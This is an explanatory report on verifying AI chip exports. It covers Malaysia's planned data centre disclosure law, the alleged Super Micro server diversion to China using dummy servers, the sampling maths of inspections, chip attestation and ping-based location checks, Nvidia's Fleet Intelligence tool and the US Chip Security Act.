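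On 12 November 2026 the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the aim is to ensure that US-restricted chips stay in the country for domestic use.

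The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. A Malaysian analyst said operators had not previously had to disclose this information, and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Companies that rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

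In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry introduced requirements for the export and transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Officials could compare export records made under these rules with the imports that data centres disclose, but smugglers are unlikely to declare their exports.

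Johari's statements show why the ministry needs better records. On 12 November he said that some parties had rented data centre space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later, he said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. Both statements could be true, since not every re-export breaks those rules.

He also said that anyone who re-exported chips would have to produce the manifests they had submitted, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A manifest is another signed declaration that a smuggler could falsify.

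The government has not said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. With only a total from each operator, the ministry could calculate an inventory difference, but it could not match a chip to its seller or tell whether two operators had claimed the same chips.

The electricity figures would be more useful if they came directly from the utility, since an operator that overstates its stock of chips can overstate its power use too. The utility will have readings anyway, because the government intends to bill operators for capacity they reserve but do not use. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for all 100 MW. This would make it more expensive to keep an empty building as cover, though a smuggler could reserve very little power and hope that nobody compares it with the number of imported chips.

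Site-by-site power readings are essential because the national total is so large. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) gives a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, or roughly 200 MW each, for Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects, only 55 of which had begun operating by November. The 1,000 servers in the example would need 10 MW, about 0.04 per cent of the national figure and 5 per cent of an average site's. If they disappeared from a busy site of that size, ordinary changes in workload could hide the drop.

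Johari has also said that operators need to declare only GPUs under US export controls. This saves work for sites with older or less powerful chips, but an operator could run 10 MW of undeclared equipment and let officials assume that the power was going to 1,000 servers it had already sold. To detect this, officials would need a list of the site's other large equipment or someone to inspect the racks.

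## Physical inspection and how it can be deceived

An inspector can notice an empty slot in a rack or a server of the wrong model, which a sales record or an electricity bill would not show. But the holder of the servers usually controls the building, employs the guides and knows when the inspector will come. In the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used these advantages to present replicas for inspection after the real servers had gone to China.

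### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive argues that the three men deceived the company too, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment.

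Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang is a fugitive. The following account comes from prosecutors and has not been tested at trial.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a buyer in Southeast Asia called Company-1. Press reports identify it as OBON, the Bangkok firm that allegedly lacked the power to run the servers it bought. Company-1's executives ordered servers from Super Micro at the direction of Liaw and Chang. The defendants and the executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

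Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The most specific figure for what reached China is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025 alone. At $400,000 each, that would be about 1,275 servers. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May, and in January Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*).

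Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious. As the orders grew, it put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space. According to the indictment, the buyer then went through three inspections.

- In late 2024, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who worked for Super Micro, to carry out the company's audit.
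- In August 2025, Super Micro held a stricter audit. Sun and Chang had dummy servers, which were non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes, set up in Company-1's warehouses. Sun said the job would need about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was somewhere else, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw placed new orders within days.
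- In December 2025, BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, an end-use check that takes place after delivery. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the August dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach serial number stickers, and put the dummies back in their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

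The Justice Department refers to thousands of dummy servers, while Gerut refers to hundreds in August. If Gerut is right, many of the 2,107 units may have been real servers, or that total may have been false.

The origin of the stickers is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took them off the real servers. The Justice Department says only that Sun and the broker removed and attached stickers on the boxes and the dummies. By its account, the real servers had already left, so the brokers may have been renumbering the August dummies to match the list for the December visit.

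The department calls the December staging "an attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say what the BIS officer concluded. The evidence that inspectors were deceived is stronger for August, because Super Micro kept taking orders from Company-1.

### Sun's plea and Liaw's denial

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* cites the indictment, not anything Sun said in court, for the dummy servers and the false statements to the BIS officer. His plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish every detail in the charges or prove that Liaw took part.

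Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether he has agreed to testify. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to start on 2 November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it was delayed until March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro.

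### Why the August audit failed

If the indictment is accurate, the person assigned to examine the servers never looked at them. The figure of 2,107 comes from a message by Sun, who had helped to stage the dummies. A count made by the inspected party is no more reliable than a declaration it signs.

The defendants also knew about the audit far enough ahead to hire a workforce. Nobody can build and label hundreds of replicas with an hour's notice.

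A third weakness was that only a sticker identified each server, and anyone can put a sticker with a genuine number on a metal box. Scanning 2,107 stickers therefore does not confirm that the warehouse contains 2,107 servers.

Company-1 rented the warehouses, so its staff could decide which doors to open and who would answer questions. The officer who met "Michael" in December could have asked for identification and called the law firm at a number from a public directory.

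Even if the servers in those warehouses had been real, it should have seemed suspicious that they were sitting unused in boxes. At $400,000 each, 2,107 servers would have cost about $840 million.

Sun's total also needed checking against the sales ledger. By the earlier estimate, Company-1 bought about 6,250 servers in all, almost three times as many as Sun reported. Some of the purchases may have come after August, and the average price may have been higher, so the gap does not prove that servers were missing. But Super Micro knew exactly how many it had delivered by then and could have asked to see the rest.

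### How many servers to inspect

An inspector who can tell a real server from a replica does not need to examine them all. Suppose a site has N servers, of which d are false, and the inspector picks n at random. Each false server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so it escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is then about

(1 − n/N)^d

If the inspector will accept a chance β of missing every false server, the sample should be about

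n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The formula slightly overstates how much inspection is needed. If one false server is left out of the sample, the n sampled servers must come from the other N − 1, so the next false server is slightly more likely to be chosen.

In this example, N is 2,107 and the inspector wants a 95 per cent chance of success, so β is 0.05. If every server is false, examining one is enough. If a tenth are false, d is 211 and the inspector needs to examine about 30. If a hundredth are false, d is 21 and the number rises to about 280. If only one is false, it rises to about 2,000.

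The size of the site matters much less than the share of false servers. At a site with 1,000 servers, of which 100 are false, the inspector again needs to examine about 30. Sampling therefore easily catches a smuggler who empties a warehouse. It is quite hard to catch one who takes ten servers, worth $4 million in total, from a site with 1,000, because the inspector would have to examine about 260.

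These figures depend on the inspector choosing the sample. If the warehouse manager brings out 30 boxes, the chance that a false server is among them could be zero. The inspector should also choose from the registry's list of serial numbers, because a sample drawn from the machines on the floor can't include one that is missing.

### When the inspector cannot recognise a replica

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every false server in the sample. Let q be the chance that the test exposes a replica. A false server is now caught only if the inspector picks it and the test works, which has a chance of qn/N, so the required sample grows to

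n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) ÷ q

| False servers among 2,107 | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 21 | 280 | 560 | Testing all gives an 89 per cent chance |
| 1 | 2,000 | Testing all gives a 50 per cent chance | Testing all gives a 10 per cent chance |

If the inspector only reads stickers, q is close to zero, so no sample is large enough. The August audit would have failed even if an honest person had scanned every box in all three warehouses.

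The table overstates how well weak tests perform, because it treats each result as independent. Replicas from the same workshop look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the others. If there is an even chance that a test works at all on a particular kind of replica, the inspector's chance of success cannot exceed 50 per cent, whether the sample is 30 or 2,000. Switching to a different test would help more than repeating the same one on more items.

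Opening the case is a simple improvement, since an empty one would fail inspection at once. But a smuggler could fill it with old circuit boards and heat sinks, and the inspector would then need to know what the right parts look like or bring an engineer who does.

An inspection is harder to deceive if the inspector switches the server on. The alleged dummies did not work, so this test would have exposed every one that an inspector tried. A warehouse may not have enough power to run hundreds of servers at once, but the inspector can test them one at a time, which takes a supply of about 10 kW. If each test lasts 20 minutes, 30 servers take ten hours and 280 take about 93 hours.

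A smuggler could put a cheap computer inside the case and program it to display the expected model name. To rule this out, the inspector could run a calculation that takes the declared chips a minute but would take a cheap computer hours. The inspector should supply the software and the input on the day, or the smuggler could store the right answer in advance.

This test shows that the server contains powerful chips, but not that they are the chips in the registry. To check that they match, the inspector has to read an identity from each chip. Ideally, the chip signs its reply with a key that never leaves the chip, because otherwise software on the server could report any serial number the owner chose.

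Genuine servers sometimes fail these tests. If 1 per cent of them fail to start on a given day, an inspector who tries 30 has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one that won't start. The inspector should then examine that server more closely, for example by moving its chips to a working machine, before anyone accuses the buyer.

### An inspection of the 1,000 servers

Suppose the registrar is checking the data centre from the earlier example and will accept a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 100 of the 1,000 servers are missing. The visit could proceed as follows.

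1. The registrar takes the serial numbers from the sellers' reports and asks the buyer for a floor plan showing the position of each server. The buyer has to file this plan when it installs the servers and update it after every move, so a request for it does not reveal that a visit is coming.
2. The inspectors arrive and post someone at each exit, including the loading bay. If the buyer uses three buildings, a team enters each at the same time. Otherwise the buyer could show the same servers in all three.
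3. A computer that the inspectors brought with them picks 30 serial numbers at random. Nobody at the site has seen the selection.
4. The inspectors walk straight to the 30 positions on the plan. A delay of an hour would give the staff time to swap stickers.
5. They restart each server, run the test calculation and read the identities of its eight chips.
6. If a server is missing or false, they extend the check to the whole site.

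The visit burdens the buyer even if nothing is wrong. Restarting a server for the inspection interrupts a customer's work, and a cloud company may have promised not to do so without warning. The inspectors could wait for each job to finish, or ask the operator to move it to a spare machine. A chip that can be checked while it is running would avoid the interruption.

Customers may also object to strangers handling machines that hold their data. Inspectors could start the server from their own drive with the customer's storage disconnected, though this makes the visit longer.

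### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal lets inspectors reuse the result of an earlier test. After a server has passed, they attach a numbered seal that joins it to the rack and will break if anyone opens the case or removes the machine. On the next visit they check the seal. At one minute each, checking 1,000 seals would take about 17 hours, while switching on 1,000 servers would take more than 330 hours.

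The stickers in the Super Micro case would have made poor seals, since a hair dryer loosened them. A seal has to tear or change colour when somebody removes it. A printed number is easy to copy, so some seals contain a random pattern, such as scattered reflective particles. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and compare it at the next visit. To forge the seal, a smuggler would have to reproduce the position of every particle.

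A seal's value depends as much on what it is attached to as on how hard it is to copy. A seal on a cardboard box shows that nobody has opened the box since it was sealed, but the box could have held a replica from the start. A seal only on the server's case shows that nobody has taken the chips out, but the whole server could be in another country with its seal intact.

Data centre staff have to open servers to replace failed parts, so they will break some seals for legitimate reasons. The registrar could let staff break a seal if they first report the repair and keep the old part for inspection. A site with hundreds of reported repairs would warrant a visit. Giving staff a supply of new seals would be simpler, but it would give the party under inspection control of the evidence.

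Cameras can cover the time between visits. The recordings of Sun and the broker are probably the best evidence of the December staging, and an officer who had watched them before the visit could have detected it without opening a box. The footage has to go to somebody other than the holder, who could otherwise delete it or film a different room. An overnight gap in the footage is a warning sign, although a power cut can also cause one.

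### How much warning to give

A smuggler needs time to prepare for an inspection. They might be able to build, label and deliver replicas with a week's notice but not with a day's. Borrowing real servers from another company would also take time, because the smuggler would have to find a lender and arrange lorries.

Short notice works less well once the dummies exist. Some of those from August were allegedly still available in December, and relabelling is fast. At five minutes per server, 50 pairs of people could relabel 2,107 servers in about three and a half hours. A smuggler with a permanent stock of correctly labelled dummies needs no warning. Inspectors therefore need a better test as well as a shorter notice period.

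The two measures support each other. A good test makes a convincing replica expensive, perhaps so expensive that the smuggler has to borrow real servers for the day. Short notice then makes borrowing them difficult.

An inspector from another country generally needs the consent of the buyer and the host government, and anyone who arranges the visit could warn the site. A supplier can partly address this in the sales contract. The buyer of the 1,000 servers could agree to admit inspectors within 24 hours, at any time in the first three years, and to forgo further deliveries if it refuses. A refusal would then be informative, and the supplier would still have some influence over a buyer that wanted more servers.

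The supplier should not choose the auditor alone. Chang allegedly found a friendly auditor inside Super Micro, which stood to lose Company-1, its eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, if the audit went badly. Super Micro had introduced an export control programme two decades earlier, when it was under investigation for exports to Iran, so it already had a compliance department. A registrar could assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a fee on every sale, and send a different team each time.

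### Choosing which sites to visit

Even excellent inspections cannot detect diversion at sites that inspectors never visit. Suppose officials visit 50 of 1,000 buyers each year, chosen at random, and each visit has a 95 per cent chance of exposing diversion. A smuggler then has less than a 5 per cent chance of being detected in a year and about a 14 per cent chance over three years. Doubling the number of visits would increase the chance of detection far more than raising the 95 per cent to 99.

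Officials can find more front companies by visiting buyers with warning signs first. In the earlier example, a supplier's check flagged 110 of 1,000 customers, including 12 of the 20 front companies. If officials make all 50 visits to flagged customers, they can expect to reach five or six fronts, compared with one if they choose at random.

The eight fronts that escaped the check would then be safe from inspection, and smugglers would learn to look like them. If officials keep ten of the 50 visits for buyers chosen at random from the whole list, they can expect to reach about one fewer front. But every buyer then has some chance of being visited, and over several years the random visits give an unbiased estimate of how common diversion is, provided the inspectors' tests work.

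The United States has long used targeted visits. BIS officers make end-use checks on chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department checks on arms through its Blue Lantern programme. Officials choose many of these checks because something about the buyer, the goods or the route worries them, so the share with an unfavourable result is probably higher than the share of all exports that buyers divert. An unfavourable result may also mean only that the buyer kept poor records or that nobody answered the door.

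Deception, by contrast, lowers the published share of unfavourable results. Suppose that 20 per cent of the buyers visited have diverted goods, that inspectors expose half of them, and that 5 per cent of the honest buyers fail because of untidy records. The published share would be 14 per cent, made up of 10 per cent from diverters and 4 per cent from honest buyers. Another 10 per cent of visits would count as favourable even though the buyer had diverted goods. An agency could make its figures more useful by publishing separate results for visits in which officers tested the machines and visits in which they only read the labels.

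## Chip identity and location as a check on the record

A chip with an internet connection can answer a check every hour, while an inspector may visit a data centre once a year. If the registrar knows which chip replied and how long the reply took, it can test part of a declaration without sending anyone to the site.

### Serial numbers and keys

A printed serial number is the weakest form of identity, as the allegedly relabelled dummies in the Super Micro case suggest. Servers can also report their chips' serial numbers electronically, but the owner controls the software and could make it send any list.

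Some newer AI chips can be identified more reliably because they can sign messages with a secret key, which the maker stores in the chip during production. The chip has no function for releasing this key. The maker lists the matching public key beside the chip's model and serial number, so anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from that chip.

Device attestation uses this key to check whether a response comes from a particular chip. It would work like this for each of the 8,000 chips in the server sale.

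1. The registrar sends the server a new one-time number, N, and the server passes it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, k. In symbols, σ = Sign(k, N). The server returns σ.
3. The registrar looks up the chip's serial number in the maker's list and uses the public key there to check σ.
4. If the signature is valid and arrived before N expired, the registrar records that the chip answered on that date.

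Reporters and lawmakers also use "attestation" for a company's signed statement. Here, nobody at the company signs anything.

A dummy server cannot pass this check because it has no key on the maker's list. One chip also cannot pass as two, since each chip has its own key. If the buyer moved 500 servers between two buildings to make them look like 1,000, the same keys would appear twice.

A valid signature shows that a listed chip produced it after the registrar issued N, but not where the chip was. A computer in Thailand could forward N to a chip in China over the internet and return the chip's valid signature.

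The key also stays the same when the chip changes hands, so the replies will look the same if the buyer sells the servers or rents all of them to a hidden customer. The whole check depends on the maker, since a wrong entry in the list or a leaked key could lead the registrar to accept a false chip.

### How the reply time limits the distance

Ping-based location verification also times this exchange. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the one-time number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, as saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be.

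The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and the signal moves at v kilometres per millisecond, the distance d to the chip is at most

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km. The registrar should use the higher limit if a smuggler could use a faster link than fibre, such as radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

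Suppose the buyer's data centre is in Thailand, and a landmark in Bangkok receives a valid reply from one of the chips in 5 milliseconds. If the signal travelled by fibre, the chip is at most 5 × 100 = 500 km away. By any route, it is at most 5 × 150 = 750 km away. The nearest part of China is more than 800 km from Bangkok, so the chip cannot be in China. It could still be in Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, since parts of all three are within 500 km of the city.

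The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and signing takes time. The registrar can repeat the check a hundred times and keep the fastest reply, since a single fast reply is enough to set the limit. Landmarks in several cities give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap. A distant landmark adds little. Singapore is about 1,400 km from Bangkok, so for a chip in Bangkok, the circle around a landmark in Singapore would have a radius of at least 1,400 km.

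Slow signing can make the distance limit useless. If a chip takes 50 milliseconds to sign, the registrar can conclude only that it is within about 7,500 km of the landmark. The registrar could subtract the signing time, but that is safe only if nobody finds a way to make the chip sign faster. Alternatively, the chip can prove its identity first and agree on a temporary secret with the landmark, then answer the timed messages with a quick calculation that needs the secret. This check is reliable only if the secret never leaves the chip.

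An owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 2,900 km from Bangkok, would need at least 19 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Bangkok, even over a straight link at the speed of light. A computer nearer to Bangkok cannot prepare the reply in advance, because the reply depends on a number that the landmark has only just sent.

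A cheat who adds delay therefore loses the evidence that the chip is in Thailand and gains nothing. To create false evidence, someone would have to defeat the chip's security or interfere with the landmarks, which is hard but may not be impossible. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, warns that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

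The method is also imprecise. Voltgrid News reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Central Singapore is closer than that to Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so the registrar might not know which country a chip was in.

| Result at the Bangkok landmark | What the registrar learns | What remains unknown |
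|---|---|---|
| Valid reply in 5 ms | The chip is within 750 km | The building, the owner and the user |
| Valid reply in 60 ms | The chip works and is within 9,000 km | Whether it has moved or has a slow connection |
| Valid reply from another chip | The server contains a chip that is not in its entry | Whether someone swapped it or replaced a broken part |
| No reply | Nothing about the chip's location | Whether the chip is off, broken, offline or abroad |

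### What a silent chip means

Chips sometimes stop responding for ordinary reasons. A server may be under repair, or its owner may keep it off the internet to protect secret work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, points out that reply times also reveal little about chips during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched them on.

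Smugglers would probably exploit that gap. Flying Tiger allegedly sent 16 servers straight to China. If they never went online in Taiwan, the registrar would have had no earlier location to compare with a later one. The registrar could set a deadline for each new chip's first response and ask for an explanation if none arrives.

A server's silence becomes more informative the longer it lasts. Suppose ten of the buyer's 1,000 servers are out of order on a typical day. Ten silent servers on Monday are then no cause for concern, but if the same ten are still silent six weeks later, the registrar should ask to see them. With a list of silent chips, an inspector can look for those ten first instead of sampling about 260 servers at random.

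IAPS recommends using reply times as the first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and IAPS warns that someone could use AI to fabricate the footage.

### Prototypes and other ways to locate a chip

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares chip tracking with Apple's Find My, which helps people find lost phones. A phone can usually get its position from satellites, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, satellite signals often don't get through data centre walls, and a smuggler can imitate them.

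An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that measuring reply times would be much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. It estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If the system covered 100,000 chips, that would be less than $10 each, a tiny fraction of a chip's price. People would still have to investigate chips that don't reply, and that could easily cost more than the software.

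Another approach checks whether machines are still together. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm each other's presence, so a thief would have to move all the machines together to avoid detection. This could reveal that ten servers had left a site of 1,000, but it would be less useful against a buyer who ships all 1,000 abroad together.

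Transformer and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, both report that researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips. But a demonstration on a cooperative owner's machines is limited evidence of how well the method would work against someone who wants to hide their chips.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program that customers install on their servers reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised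 locations.

The tool works with three generations of Nvidia chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but attestation is available only for the last two. The H100 and H200 chips in the Florida, Houston and California cases are Hopper chips, so the tool has to rely on data from a server that the owner controls. The H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could add attestation for at least some of these chips.

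On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia provides the software free and said it would help against "possible smuggling and diversion". But in early October, Nvidia had told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had, Infobae reports.

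Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but no outside party has checked that figure. It is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and did not list the models the requirement covers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed any penalties but also plans physical checks after delivery.

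The requirement would not have applied to Janford or Hao Global, because both were American. A foreign front company could leave the software uninstalled and ship the servers on. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the chips that report through the software with the chips it has sold, and many of those sales go through server makers and distributors.

Customers will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any data outside these audits. A registry that saw only what customers chose to show at an audit would learn much less than one that sent its own one-time numbers.

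### CSET's cost comparison

In September 2026, CSET published a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen on ways to locate chips. Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise, lists the five categories of methods they compared: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, inferences about location from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

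The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also had problems with accuracy or verifiability.

To compare the two methods that qualified, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The ranking held under a wide range of assumptions, so it is fairly robust. It makes sense because a landmark can ping thousands of chips for little more than the cost of pinging one, while every extra site needs another visit.

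The simulation is weaker evidence of how many smugglers a real system would catch. Feldgoise said that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. An unexplained failure to answer a ping also falls far short of proof in court. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a few physical inspections.

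### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in the Senate and the House of Representatives in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

The act would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips and let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. A 2025 draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee lists three examples.

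- The exporter or another party could carry out periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, could periodically certify that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce would first have to find that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them.
- Landmark servers could use pings to check the chips' location.

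Under the second option, Commerce would again accept a company's signature as evidence. The condition about control could make this reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The condition should exclude a firm that resells the chips, but Commerce would have to look beyond the certificate to identify such a firm. A US headquarters is little reassurance on its own, since Janford had one too.

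*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes long passages of the committee's text and compares its deadlines with those of the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but readers can read the quoted clauses directly, and the 180-day deadline also appears in the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
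|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce sets rules for reporting possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms that it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

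If the act became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and any stronger ones could take until December 2030. These are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", which allows surprise visits but does not require them. If Commerce accepted yearly audits with a month's notice, a buyer could meet the requirement with methods like those the defendants allegedly used on Super Micro.

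The reporting rule could be more useful. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". A chip that stops responding could therefore have to be reported even without evidence that it has moved. The rule would also cover attempts to tamper with the mechanism.

This test is narrower than the one a registry needs. A 5-millisecond reply from Bangkok would show that a chip was not in China, which could satisfy the act. A registrar would still want to know whether the owner had moved the chip from Thailand to Cambodia.

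The committee's text also allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of each exported chip. PolicyRisk, summarising the version first introduced, adds that Commerce could require licence holders to supply the information. Keeping the record is optional, so the act could pass without leading to a registry.

### The December defence bill

Supporters have tried to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's view that the endorsement was significant.

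The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes". Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, but she expected it within days. The deadlines in the March version could therefore still change, and both chambers had yet to pass the defence bill.

According to Eastland, the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET found that inventory tools were not secure enough, so if Commerce accepts an ordinary inventory program, a dishonest owner may be able to satisfy the law with false data. CSET recommended that BIS accept any method that meets its four criteria, which for now would mean pings or physical inspections.

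### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

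Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster supports the bill, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account more believable. The association could still be right about some of its other members, whose chips may lack a suitable key. No one has publicly shown that a system can follow every exported chip through years of resale and repair.

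A separate objection is that tracking could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could compromise the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. Mark Dalton complains in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that adding the Chip Security Act to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate about it.

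The risk depends on the program's design. A program that only passes a number to the chip and returns a signature gives an attacker little to exploit, but one that can change settings or switch chips off would be far more dangerous if a hacker took control of it. TecnoAndroid describes Fleet Intelligence as read-only, which should limit the damage.

Supporters of the bill overstate what its text forbids. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That would stop Commerce from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from adding one voluntarily. The act would not give officials a way to disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans a stricter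 bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

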